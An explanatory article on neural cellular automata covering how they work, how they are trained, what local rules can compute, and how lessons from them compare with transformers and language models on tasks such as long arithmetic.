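# Neural cellular automata as small, fully visible systems for studying learned computation, and how far their lessons reach

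## Cellular automata, learned rules and language models

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update their states by the same rule. Each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of nearby cells. In a neural cellular automaton (NCA), the rule is a small neural network that is trained rather than written by a programmer. Alexander Mordvintsev at Google and three co-authors introduced the current design in 2020 to grow pictures from a single cell. Researchers have since trained NCAs to mark out regions in medical scans, read handwritten digits, solve Sudoku puzzles and judge whether a string of symbols obeys a grammar.

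The 2020 network has about 8,000 adjustable numbers, while the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT have hundreds of billions or more. Neural cellular automata are small enough that anyone with a laptop can record everything that happens inside them, which makes them attractive to researchers who want to know how a trained system comes to compute something. It is much less clear whether what they learn carries over to language models.

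### A rule worked by hand

The simplest cellular automata have a single row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. A cell's neighbourhood is the cell itself plus the one on its left and the one on its right. There are eight possible neighbourhoods, from 000 to 111, and a rule lists the cell's next value for each. A step applies the rule once to the whole row. *A New Kind of Network?* (Spitznagel and Keuper, 2026), a review of the field, uses Rule 110 as its example. Under Rule 110, a cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless all three cells in its neighbourhood are 1, in which case it becomes 0.

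Take seven cells, count everything beyond the edges as 0, and start with a single 1 in cell 6.

| Step | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 | Cell 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At step 1, cell 5 becomes 1 because its right-hand neighbour was 1. Cell 4 becomes 1 at step 2 for the same reason. At step 3 the exception applies for the first time. Cell 5 and both its neighbours were 1, so cell 5 becomes 0, which leaves a gap in the pattern. The 1 in cell 6 cannot affect cell 3 before step 3, because influence crosses only one cell per step.

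There are 2^8 = 256 rules of this kind, few enough for a person to try them all, but slightly more complex automata have far too many. The Game of Life, the best-known cellular automaton, also has two states but uses a neighbourhood of nine cells, and Spitznagel and Keuper count 2^512 possible rules for such a grid. A single row with K states per cell has K^(K^3) possible rules. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) uses K = 16, which gives 16^4096 rules, many of which produce only frozen patterns or noise.

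### Replacing the rule with a network

Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020), in *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, reversed the problem by choosing a pattern and using training to search for a rule that would produce it. Their cells hold continuous numbers rather than only 0 or 1. As Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of ‘Game of Life’* explains, the standard training method works only if small changes have small effects, and a jump from 0 to 1 is too large.

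*Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (Masumori, Sato and Ikegami, 2026) retrained the 2020 design and described its parts. Each cell's state is a vector of 16 numbers, called channels. Four channels give the cell's colour and opacity, which training compares with the target picture. The other 12 are hidden channels with no assigned meaning. Mordvintsev told Quanta Magazine that "it just doesn't work" without them.

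One step then goes as follows.

Each update begins with a perception step, which uses convolution. A convolution filter is a 3 × 3 block of multipliers laid over a cell and its eight neighbours. It multiplies each value by the number over it and adds the nine results. The 2020 design has three filters. One returns the cell's own value. Another, a Sobel filter, measures how steeply a channel rises from left to right. Its rows are (−1, 0, 1), (−2, 0, 2) and (−1, 0, 1), so it gives 0 on a uniform patch and 4 where the left column holds 0s and the right column 1s. The third filter measures vertical change in the same way. Applying three filters to 16 channels gives 48 numbers per cell.

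Those 48 numbers go into the update network, which is the same network for every cell. It computes 128 weighted sums, replaces the negative ones with zero, and combines the results into 16 outputs. That takes 48 × 128 + 128 × 16 = 8,192 weights plus a few offsets, hence "about 8,000". The outputs are changes to the 16 channels, and the cell adds them to what it already has:

x(t+1) = x(t) + f(neighbourhood)

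Here x(t) is the cell's state at step t, and f stands for the filters and the network together. Finally, a separate random draw for each cell determines whether it updates. In the original model, half the cells on average skip any given step and keep their old state.

*Self-Organising Textures* (2021), a follow-up from the same group, gives two decent reasons for the random skipping. Without it, a physical machine built this way would need a clock shared by every cell. Skipping also lets cells that start out identical become different. If they all updated together, they would stay identical, since each would get the same inputs.

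Eight thousand weights is a lot for a rule. Quanta Magazine cites simulations in which a network with 25 parameters could express the Game of Life. But finding a rule by training takes more parameters than executing one, and the larger network can also do more. For example, some of the pictures grown by the 2020 rule regrew after someone erased part of them.

Later designs keep the local updates but change much of the rest. *Applications of Neural Cellular Automata* (Lemke, Ihm and colleagues, 2026) defines an NCA as a system in which each cell keeps a state and repeatedly updates it by a shared local rule with continuous weights. The neighbourhood must be smaller than the whole image, and training must run the rule for at least two steps in a row. The definition does not require the network's output to be added to the old state, or cells to skip updates. Wei (2026), in *On the Emergence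 of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*, trained a grid to recognise legal arithmetic expressions using a network that outputs the new state directly, with every cell updating at every step.

Lemke and colleagues do not count a network as an NCA if its cells pass intermediate results to their neighbours within a step. Wei's network does this by applying two 3 × 3 convolutions in sequence, so strictly speaking it is a recurrent convolutional network. The distinction matters little, because influence still travels a short fixed distance per step (two cells instead of one), and Wei and most readers call the network an NCA.

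### How training finds the weights

Training starts from weights that do nothing useful and needs a loss, a single number for how wrong the output is. In the 2020 model the loss is the average squared difference between the four visible channels and the target picture. For every weight there is a slope: how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The full list of slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent moves each weight a little way against its slope and repeats this thousands of times. In its plainest form,

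new weight = old weight − η × slope

where η is a small constant. Backpropagation is the method for getting all the slopes cheaply. It applies the chain rule of calculus backwards from the loss through the computation, and one such pass yields every slope, where the naive method would nudge 8,000 weights one at a time. An NCA uses the same weights at every step, so the training program treats a whole run (64 to 96 steps for Masumori and colleagues) as one long computation, works back through all of it, and adds up each weight's slopes across the steps. Lemke and colleagues note the price, which is slow training and heavy use of memory.

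This loss does not include the hidden channels or the steps before the last. People study them in large part because nobody specified what should appear there.

### Brackets and the two kinds of language

Formal languages are better targets than pictures for studying computation, because nobody can say what the right internal process for producing a picture would be. A formal language is a set of strings, and many formal languages have a known algorithm that decides without error whether a string belongs. Researchers can compare a trained system's internals with that algorithm.

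Regular languages are those that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. An example is the set of strings made of any number of a's followed by any number of b's. The machine has to remember only whether a b has appeared and whether an a has appeared after it.

A machine with fixed memory cannot, however, determine for every string of brackets whether it is correctly matched, as (()()) is and (() is not. If a machine has ten memory states and we run it separately on zero, one, two and so on up to ten opening brackets, at least two of those eleven runs must end in the same state. Suppose the runs with three and seven brackets do. The machine must then treat any continuation of the two strings alike. But three closing brackets complete the shorter string and leave the longer one unfinished, so the machine gets one of them wrong. A machine with more states can handle deeper nesting,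 but it still fails at some depth.

Matched brackets form a context-free language. Context-free languages include all the regular languages and more, and their grammars let phrases of the same kind nest inside one another without limit. In the grammar for brackets, a string is either empty or consists of an opening bracket, a string, a closing bracket and another string. With one kind of bracket, a counter that can grow without limit is enough memory. With two kinds, the machine must also remember the order in which brackets opened, because ([)] has the right number of each but is incorrectly nested.

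If no string nests more than five deep, the bracket language is regular, because a counter that stops at five can recognize it. Every actual test has some maximum depth, so a bounded counter can pass it. Longer strings don't necessarily test greater depth, since a string of a thousand brackets can repeat () throughout and never go deeper than one. A perfect score on a bracket test therefore means little unless we know how deep the strings went and whether training had already covered those depths.

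### Transformers, side by side

Large language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017. The model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each position in the text a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer has two parts. For each position, the first part, attention, computes a score for that position and every earlier one, turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1, and uses them to mix information from those positions into the current one. The second part is a small network that processes each position on its own. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training uses gradient descent and backpropagation, as for an NCA. The loss is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability.

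Attention lets the ten-thousandth token draw on the first within a single layer. In an NCA, the same information would have to pass from cell to cell. In *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026) trained NCAs on mazes, Sudoku and visual puzzles. They found that this cell-to-cell communication made the NCAs need more iterations than globally connected networks, though the total arithmetic stayed modest.

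| | Neural cellular automaton | Transformer in a large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read from whom | A cell reads only its near neighbours, usually the eight around it | A position reads directly from any earlier position |
| Same rule at every step? | Yes, one set of weights for all cells and all steps | No, all positions share weights but each layer has its own |
| Number of parameters | About 8,000 in the 2020 model; 10,000 to 10.5 million for Etcheverry and colleagues | 175 billion in GPT-3 (2020); more than a trillion in some later models |
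| What it trains on | Usually one narrow task, such as a picture, mazes or strings from one grammar | Trillions of tokens of text and code, then further training on feedback |

The boundary between NCAs and transformers is less sharp than the table makes it look. Transformer layers, like NCAs, add their output to what was there before. Sandler and colleagues (2020), in *Image segmentation via Cellular Automata*, took this additive form from the residual blocks of ordinary image networks, and they say the critical difference is that an NCA applies the same rule throughout. But looped transformers also reuse their layers. Some NCAs also have attention, restricted to the neighbourhood. Etcheverry and colleagues tried this and found that the trained attention came to depend only on a neighbour's position, not its state. They got better results with a simpler fixed version.

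Size and architecture can also vary independently. Wei trained transformers with as few as 9,121 parameters for comparison. If a finding from a cellular automaton does not appear in a large language model, the reason might be locality, scale or training data, and comparing only those two systems cannot show which.

### What a small system is for

One reason to study small systems is that large ones are hard to explain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal workings. These explanations are often incomplete, because an analysis finds one pathway that matters but leaves open how many others contribute. The work also scales poorly, since most current methods trace how a model arrived at one specific token, while the behaviour of interest may stretch over pages. Wei also worries about probes,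 the auxiliary networks trained to read some property off a model's internal numbers. A powerful probe may work out the property on its own, in which case the structure it reports was never in the model.

These problems don't arise when a researcher can print the whole grid. But researchers may be able to record every weight and state of a fully observable system at every step and still not understand it. Masumori and colleagues remark that earlier work mostly treated the hidden channels as opaque, even though every value in them could be read. Wei inspected and disturbed the trained grid at length and still concedes that understanding of its internal structure "remains rather limited".

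Researchers also study these grids for different reasons. Etcheverry and colleagues are partly interested in hardware, since cells that exchange data only with their neighbours might run on machines that use less energy to move it around. Masumori and colleagues are interested in self-repair. Wei is interested in language models, but describes the grammar-trained grid as "an independent instance of the same phenomenon" and explicitly not as a model of them. A model is useful to the extent that it resembles what it stands in for, whereas an instance need not resemble the other system in detail. But calling the grid an instance requires a definition of the phenomenon that is broad enough to cover both systems and narrow enough to be worth knowing about. Wei's conclusion lists it as an open question whether the grid and large language models are doing the same kind of thing, which is in tension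 with the introduction's claim that the grid is an instance of the same phenomenon.

Even between two language models, it is hard to know whether a finding in one should hold in the other. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) argues that the field has no clear principles for deciding this, and that "the same mechanism" can mean several things, such as the same function, the same place in the network, or the same time of appearance during training. Trott checked one very simple component, attention from each token to the one just before it, in small transformers of four sizes, with nine random starting points per size. In nearly all of them, it emerged at about the same point in training, after roughly two billion tokens, but its position in the network varied much more. All of the models belonged to one family and were trained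 on the same text.

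## Theory of what local rules can compute, and how long they take

In the Rule 110 example, the 1 in cell 6 could not affect cell 3 before the third step. Every cellular automaton has such a speed limit. Suppose each cell reads neighbours up to r cells away, where r is the radius of the neighbourhood. After one step, a cell's state depends on cells within distance r. After two steps the distance is 2r, because those cells had read others up to r further out. After t steps it is r × t. The cells within that distance make up the light cone, a term from physics, where no influence travels faster than light. In a single row with r = 1, the light cone after ten steps has 21 cells. On a grid with the usual 3 × 3 neighbourhood, it is a square of 21 × 21 cells.

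### The minimum number of steps

The light cone sets a minimum time for any decision that depends on the whole input. Suppose one cell must report the parity of a row of L bits, meaning whether the number of 1s is odd. Flipping any single bit changes the right answer. But if a bit lies outside the reporting cell's light cone, the cell ends up in the same state whether that bit is 0 or 1, so it gets one of the two cases wrong. If the farthest bit is d cells away, the number of steps must therefore satisfy

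t ≥ d / r

With r = 1 and 1,000 cells, that comes to 999 steps if the answer appears at one end of the row and 500 if it appears in the middle. Training cannot reduce these numbers, and the random skipping in the 2020 design can only slow the computation down. Arranging the same bits in a 32 × 32 grid does help, because no cell is then more than 16 steps from the centre.

The bound depends on distance, not on the total amount of work, because all the cells compute at once. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by hand takes about n² small products, but *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015) points to a known cellular automaton that multiplies two n-bit numbers in a number of steps proportional to n.

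### Universality

With enough steps, some local rules can compute anything a computer can. A rule is universal, or Turing-complete, if it can imitate every Turing machine when given a suitable starting row. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape.

In 2004, Matthew Cook published a proof that Rule 110 is universal. Rule 110 produces gliders, small patterns that travel along the row and change when they collide. Cook found starting rows in which the gliders act as symbols and their collisions delete and append symbols according to a fixed list. This procedure can imitate any Turing machine. The eight-entry rule never changes, so the program and its data both have to be in the starting row, which must continue forever in both directions. *A Path to Universal Neural Cellular Automata* (Béna, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) lists similar proofs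 for the Game of Life and several other automata.

These are proofs that a suitable starting row exists. Training instead searches for a rule, with the input format already given, and we can't infer from Cook's proof which rule it will find or whether that rule will compute correctly.

Béna and colleagues tried to train an NCA towards universal computation. They split each cell's state into a part that changes during a run and a fixed part, which they call hardware. The hardware determines how strongly each of several small networks inside the shared rule contributes to the update. With different hardware for each task, a single rule learned to move, multiply, transpose and rotate small matrices.

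They then used the grid to run a simple classifier of handwritten digits, which is a single multiplication by a 784 × 10 matrix. They had trained the grid only on 8 × 8 products, so they split the large multiplication into blocks of that size and added up the results. The original classifier was right about 84% of the time and the grid's version about 60%. Béna and colleagues attribute the drop to errors that spread across the many small products. An ordinary program did the splitting and adding, and when they chained operations, someone had to swap the hardware between them. The grid can therefore perform a useful set of matrix operations but is still far from a universal machine, and they call the work a first step.

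Universality remains unproven for the best-known continuous automata, whose cells hold smoothly varying numbers. A slight disturbance can grow until a cell no longer represents the symbol it should.

### Wei's three postulates

A remedy for such drift is part of Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, a February paper separate from the grammar experiments. Wei asks why a network that has learned to add 16-digit numbers often fails on 32-digit ones. Correct answers on inputs longer than any seen in training are known as length generalisation, and Wei proposes three postulates for achieving it:

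1. Locality. Information travels at a finite speed, so a cell's update may depend only on its neighbourhood.
2. Symmetry. The same rule applies at every position and at every step. Otherwise, what a network learned about the tenth digit would tell us nothing about the hundredth.
3. Stability. The system settles into discrete attractors. An attractor is a state, or a cycle of states, to which the system returns from nearby states.

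Wei explains stability by comparing videotapes with DVDs. Each copy of a videotape adds a little noise to the last, but a DVD can be copied any number of times because it stores 0s and 1s, and a slightly blurred 1 is still read as a 1. Wei's network removes small errors in a similar way at each step. It computes a score for every symbol a cell might hold, and the cell takes the symbol with the highest score, so small numerical errors disappear unless they change which symbol scores highest. The run stops when a step changes nothing.

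A system that obeys all three postulates is a cellular automaton, and Wei takes this as a derivation of the architecture from first principles. Wei's claim that these are constraints "any generalizing system must satisfy" is too strong. The adders in processor chips commonly violate locality by using long wires to combine information about distant carries, yet these designs are exact at any width an engineer chooses to build. The postulates work better as a design method: if the local rule is correct, a system built this way will stay correct.

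### A carry travelling along a row

Wei tested the recipe on parity and binary addition, training on inputs of length 16. In the parity task, each cell must output whether the number of 1s up to and including its own position is odd. A cell can compute this from its own bit and its left-hand neighbour's answer, so correct answers spread from the left at one cell per step. The last of L cells is correct after L steps, and one more step is needed to confirm that nothing is changing, which gives the L + 1 steps Wei measured.

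| Length | Parity, steps | Addition of random numbers, steps | Addition, worst case, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| 256 | 257 | 8 | 257 |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 16 | 10,001 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,001 | 22 | 1,000,001 |

Every answer was exact, although Wei ran only one parity example at the greatest length. The addition network has only 99 parameters, and Wei reports 41 parameters for the parity network in one place and 57 in another.

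The gap between 22 steps and 1,000,001 is easiest to understand by working a small sum. Take 0111 + 0001, or 7 + 1. Each cell handles one column. It holds the two input bits for that column, a digit of the sum and a carry for the neighbour on its left. At every step it adds its two bits to the carry its right-hand neighbour held one step earlier. All carries start at 0. (This is one simple way to set up the rule, and Wei's network may encode it differently.)

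| Step | Digits of the sum | Carries held |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0110 | 0001 |
| 2 | 0100 | 0011 |
| 3 | 0000 | 0111 |
| 4 | 1000 | 0111 |
| 5 | 1000 | 0111 |

At step 1 the rightmost column adds 1 and 1, writes 0 and holds a carry. The next column receives that carry at step 2, so its digit changes from 1 to 0 and it also holds a carry. The carry reaches the leftmost column at step 4, giving 1000, or 8. Step 5 changes nothing, so the run stops after L + 1 steps. Wei's worst case is the same sum with a longer row of 1s.

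Carries rarely travel far when the bits are random. A column with two 0s stops any incoming carry, and a column with two 1s produces a carry whether or not one arrives. The outgoing carry depends on the incoming one only in columns with one 0 and one 1, which make up half of all random columns. The chance that a carry travels k columns is therefore 2^−k, as Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) observe in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*. Among L columns we expect roughly L × 2^−k carries to travel that far, which falls below 1 once k exceeds log₂ L. For a million columns, log₂ L is about 20, close to the 22 steps in the table. The counts for short rows are noisier, varying between 8 and 11 steps for lengths from 16 to 1,024.

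### What a finite table guarantees

Wei trained the network on randomly sampled states, each paired with the correct next state under a rule Wei already knew. The network didn't have to work out a procedure from sums and their answers, so it is less surprising that it generalised from 16 digits to a million with no errors.

The addition rule above has only eight cases, since a cell reads two input bits and one carry. Every column is one of these cases, and the rounding at each step keeps errors from building up. By induction, a network that gets all eight right will therefore add numbers of any length exactly, and the million-digit test mainly confirms that the program has no bugs.

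In Wei's third test, a network learned Rule 110 from rows of 32 random cells, where each of the eight neighbourhoods appears about four times per row. It then predicted single steps perfectly on rows of up to 1,000 cells. Wei infers that the architecture is universal because Rule 110 is. This adds little, since any network that can store the rule's eight table entries would also be universal, given unlimited cells.

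Wei acknowledges that the training signal comes from known rules and leaves the discovery of rules to future work. Training took seconds, which Wei explains relied on having the correct next state for every transition. When only the final answer is available, the theory gives no reason to expect training to find the right table.

The induction itself is sound and applies well beyond cellular automata. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) trained a small vision-language model to do pencil-and-paper arithmetic on a digital sheet. The model sees three cells at a time and carries nothing else over from one step to the next, so it can encounter only 2,446 different views. Mohsenvand used the proof checker Lean to prove that the model is exact on inputs of every length if and only if it is exact on every one of these views, provided that the ordinary program that moves the view works correctly. The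 model was exact on all 2,446. Because it contains attention layers, it also shows that the network need not be a cellular automaton; the guarantee depends on how much each step can read.

Checking all of Mohsenvand's addition table is safer than testing it with long sums. Nine test sums of 4 to 1,024 digits reached only 202 of the table's 242 views, so a mistake in any of the other 40 would have gone unnoticed.

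Most NCAs don't have such a table. Cells in the 2020 design hold continuous numbers and never round them to symbols, so there is no short list of situations to check. Such a rule may still work at great lengths, but tests at short lengths can't prove that it does.

### The Neural GPU

Kaiser and Sutskever's Neural GPU of 2015 is an older system that had to learn its procedure from examples giving only the input and the finished answer, with no intermediate states. It had about 30,000 parameters and repeatedly applied the same small convolutions to a grid of continuous numbers, running for n steps on an input of length n. Kaiser and Sutskever compared it to a cellular automaton, and Price and colleagues later called it one.

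Kaiser and Sutskever trained the Neural GPU to add and multiply binary numbers of up to 20 bits and found no errors on numbers of up to 2,000 bits. To get this result, they trained 729 versions with different settings and random starting points, and usually only a few of them worked at 2,000 bits.

A year later, Price and colleagues found failures that the earlier tests had missed. Their trained models were right on more than 99% of random sums much longer than those in training, yet typically failed when a carry had to travel more than 20 columns. Random sums hardly ever contain such a carry, because the chance of a carry travelling that far is 2^−20, about one in a million. Adding long carries to the training data only partly fixed this. The training numbers had 20 digits, and the models then usually handled carries of length 20 but not 30.

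The random seed mattered a great deal here too. Price and colleagues trained 1,121 decimal adders that differed only in their seed and measured the carry length at which each began to fail more than half the time. For 94% of them it was between 7 and 9 digits, while the best reached 112. By rough extrapolation, they estimated that it would take 200 million attempts to find one that could carry across 1,000 digits. A multiplication model that did well on random 100-digit numbers could multiply 2 by 2 but failed when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it.

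The redesigned Neural GPU in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (2017) learned binary multiplication in 800 training steps instead of 30,000 and kept errors under 1% on inputs 100 times longer than those in training. But a model could fail on every long carry and still have an average error under 1%.

The architecture behind these results is universal in principle and can certainly represent exact addition. The 1,121 adders show that training may still produce rules that fall far short of what the architecture can represent. They also show that different runs can produce rules of very different quality, so results from a single trained grid deserve some caution.

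### The depth limit on transformers

Attention can carry information across any distance in a transformer's input in a single layer. The transformer is limited by its depth, because the number of layers does not grow with the input, so one pass allows only a fixed number of operations in sequence.

*Let Me Think!* (2025) states this limit in terms of circuits built from AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, where a majority gate outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. These circuits can approximate any fixed-depth transformer extremely closely, so a transformer of this kind cannot solve a problem outside TC⁰ in a single pass on long enough inputs. Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that deciding whether a path connects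 two points in a network is outside TC⁰.

Wei lists the depth limit as one reason transformers fail to generalise, but it can't be the reason for parity or addition, because both are in TC⁰. For parity, one layer of majority gates padded with constants can test whether the input has at least one 1, at least two, and so on. Those tests give the exact count, and a few more gates determine whether it is odd. Bie, Dick and colleagues also note in *AI-rithmetic* (2026) that transformers can in principle add exactly. If a transformer gets sums wrong, we should look first at what it learned in training.

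Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that predicting the state of Rule 110 after many steps is as hard as any problem an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps. If a fixed number of layers could make this prediction, a fixed number of layers could also solve all of those problems, which few theorists expect.

Two well-studied methods get past the limit. The first is chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Each new token requires another pass, and the model can read what it has already written, so the text serves as memory. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), the proofs typically have the transformer write down the state and tape of a Turing machine at each step, and with unlimited text it can imitate any such machine. With limited text, *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*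 (2026) reports that a number of steps proportional to the input length is enough for every regular language, and that T steps are enough to simulate any circuit with T gates.

The other way is to loop, passing the data through the same layers repeatedly. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a transformer can solve problems that are probably outside TC⁰ even if the number of loops grows only with the logarithm of the input length. With the same number of written steps, it would still be limited to TC⁰. Each loop updates every position, whereas each written step adds only one token. *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025) cites a proof that T loops can reproduce T steps of chain of thought.

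An NCA needs such repetition more than a transformer does. If it stops after a fixed number of steps, each cell's state depends only on a fixed neighbourhood, so the NCA can't even compute the parity of a long row, which a fixed-depth transformer can in principle do.

Measurements match the theory, at least in direction. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many simple look-up-and-combine steps language models could carry out in one turn. They managed only a few without chain of thought and many more with it.

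### Long arithmetic in current language models

Wei opens by claiming that language models "completely collapse" on addition when the numbers are longer than those in training. Evidence from older models gives this some support. Bie and colleagues asked models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to add two numbers and write only the answer, with 100 problems for every length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most models made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Many of the errors were wrong carries or misaligned numbers.

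Newer models do far better. In October 2026, Mohsenvand tested ten language models on 220 problems, made up of sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. The strongest models could reason at length but had no calculator.

| Model | All 220 problems | Sums of 300 digits (of 20) | Sums of 1,000 digits (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 217 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 216 | 19 | 17 |
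| Gemini 4 Argon | 207 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 199 | 18 | 2 |

The first three solved every product and every sum of up to 100 digits. Most of Gemini's failures came from reaching its limit of 32,768 tokens, and the same was true of most of the open-weight models. DeepSeek solved two 1,000-digit sums, and the other open-weight models solved none. The earlier study used different models and gave them a different amount of room to reason, so comparing the two results can't show which change made the difference.

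Wei holds that any accuracy below 100% on a task like addition proves that a model has not learned the rule at all, which seems too harsh. If columns failed independently, a model that added 1,000-digit numbers correctly 19 times out of 20 would fail on roughly one column in 20,000. A failure rate that low would be hard to achieve without learning something very close to the rule.

Still, this comparison may well have the blind spot that Price and colleagues found in 2016. In decimal addition, a column passes on an incoming carry only if its digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten, so the longest run of such columns in a random 1,000-digit sum is usually only about three. If Mohsenvand's program drew the digits at random, the comparison tested whether models can keep their place in very long numbers much more than whether they can handle a long carry.

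Testing a larger set of sums cannot settle the matter completely either. Mohsenvand also proved that when each step can read all the earlier ones, as in chain of thought, no finite set of tests can guarantee correctness at every length. For any such set, Mohsenvand constructs a decoder with one attention head that pushes the output towards a wrong answer. The push grows with the length of the text, but it changes the answer only beyond the longest test. The construction is artificial, and nothing suggests that GPT-6.1 Sol contains anything like it, but passing more sums of limited length could not rule it out.

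## Training a local rule from a sparse global signal

Wei's addition network was easy to train because every example paired a state with the correct next state. Researchers can rarely provide the correct state for every step. If they want a grid to grow a picture, they have the finished picture but don't know what the hidden channels should hold halfway through. If they want a grid to classify strings, they may have only a yes or no for each string. When the target specifies less, training has to find more of the procedure, which makes the grid a better example of learned computation.

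### How much the target fixes

The densest training signal gives a target for every transition, as in the addition network, so errors never have to be traced back more than one step.

The 2020 picture-growing model has a target for every cell, but only at the end of a run and only for 4 of the 16 channels. *Self-classifying MNIST Digits* (2020) uses the same kind of supervision to train cells to identify a handwritten digit. Each cell corresponds to one pixel, and only the cells on the pen strokes are active. A cell has one fixed channel for the brightness of its pixel, nine channels for general use and ten for the possible labels. After 20 steps, training compares the label channels of every active cell with the correct label, which is the same for all cells in the digit. A cell in the middle of a straight stroke could belong to a 1, a 4, a 7 or a 9, so it can give the right label only if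 information reaches it from elsewhere in the digit.

A target can also fix relations between cells and leave the individual values open. *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata* (Spitznagel and Keuper, 2026) trains NCAs on Sudoku this way. Each cell assigns a probability to each digit. For each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes, and for each digit, the loss measures how far the probabilities for that digit are from adding up to 1. Any valid solution passes all 27 × 9 = 243 checks, so the loss also works for puzzles with several solutions. A separate term covers the clues.

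For textures, the target is a statistic of the whole image. *Self-Organising Textures* runs the grid for 32 to 64 steps and feeds the result to an image-recognition network whose weights stay fixed. It then computes Gram matrices, which record how strongly each pair of that network's feature detectors responds in the same places, summed over the image. Because the sum doesn't keep positions, an image of zebra stripes scores well wherever the stripes fall.

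The simplest whole-image statistic is an average. In another of Spitznagel and Keuper's tasks, the grid must end up exactly half black and half white. Each of N pixels has a value x between −1 (black) and 1 (white), and the main part of the loss is m², where m is the average of these values. The slope of m² with respect to each pixel is 2m/N, so if the image is too white, every pixel gets an equal push towards black and the main loss term doesn't indicate which ones should flip. A weaker second term pushes each pixel towards pure black or pure white. An NCA with a 3 × 3 neighbourhood reached the exact balance in 26% of tests on average, and one with a 5 × 5 neighbourhood in 95.3%. The wider neighbourhood probably helped the cells coordinate, but it also doubled the number of parameters.

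Wei's grammar network has the sparsest target of all, a single value at one cell that should be 1 if the string is legal and 0 if not. Wei describes this as "nothing more than a 1-bit boundary signal", which is true of each string, but training as a whole supplied many more bits. It took about 2,000 updates with 64 fresh strings each, for a total of roughly 128,000 labels, or about seven per weight.

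### Backpropagation through repeated steps

A row of three cells shows how a target at one cell can train a rule that every cell uses. The rule has a single weight, w, and sets each cell's new value to w times the old value of its left-hand neighbour. Cell 1 starts at 1 and the others at 0. Cell 3 should hold 1 after two steps, and the loss is only the squared difference between cell 3's value and that target. The weight is currently 0.5.

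1. Unroll the run by writing both steps out as one long computation, with a separate copy of w for each use of the rule. After step 1, cell 2 holds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. After step 2, cell 3 holds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
2. Compute the loss, which is (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625. Its slope with respect to cell 3's value is 2 × (0.25 − 1) = −1.5.
3. Send the slope back through each copy of the rule. Cell 3's copy of w multiplied 0.5, so its slope is −1.5 × 0.5 = −0.75. The slope with respect to cell 2's value is −1.5 × w, also −0.75. Cell 2's copy of w multiplied 1, so its slope is −0.75 too.
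4. Add the contributions, since all the copies are really the same weight. The total is −1.5. With η = 0.1, w rises from 0.5 to 0.65, and cell 3 would now end at about 0.42.

Half of the total came from cell 2, which has no target. The new w applies to every cell, including those in longer rows that training never used. A single supervised cell can therefore shape the rule everywhere, provided its value depends on updates elsewhere. Backpropagation follows the light cone in reverse, so an input too far away to affect the supervised cell within the run contributes nothing.

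A drawback of adding the contributions is that they can partly cancel. If one cell would do better with a larger w and another with a smaller one, their slopes have opposite signs, and w moves only by what is left.

The toy example also shows why gradients fade or explode. If the row has 13 cells and the run lasts 12 steps, cell 13 ends up holding w¹². The slope for each copy of w contains the factor w¹¹, which is about 0.0005 for w = 0.5 and about 86 for w = 1.5. In a real rule the factors differ from step to step, and many routes lead from one cell to another, but the repeated multiplication remains. When the gradient fades, the weights hardly respond to mistakes about distant inputs, and when it explodes, one batch of examples can change the weights so much that earlier progress is lost.

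The 2020 design adds a change to the old state, which helps keep the gradient from fading. If the change is small, the gradient passing back through a cell's own old value is multiplied by a number close to 1. Wei's network lacks this protection because it computes each new state from scratch and passes it through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and whose slope is never more than 1/4. Over twelve steps, the sigmoids alone would shrink the gradient by a factor of at least 4¹², or nearly 17 million, though large weights elsewhere in the step can make up for this.

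### Keeping training stable

The loss is computed only at the end of a run. If every run had exactly 64 steps, the grid could show the right picture at step 64 and then change into something else. Training therefore uses a random number of steps for each run. As *Self-Organising Textures* explains, the pattern then has to be good at any step where the run might stop.

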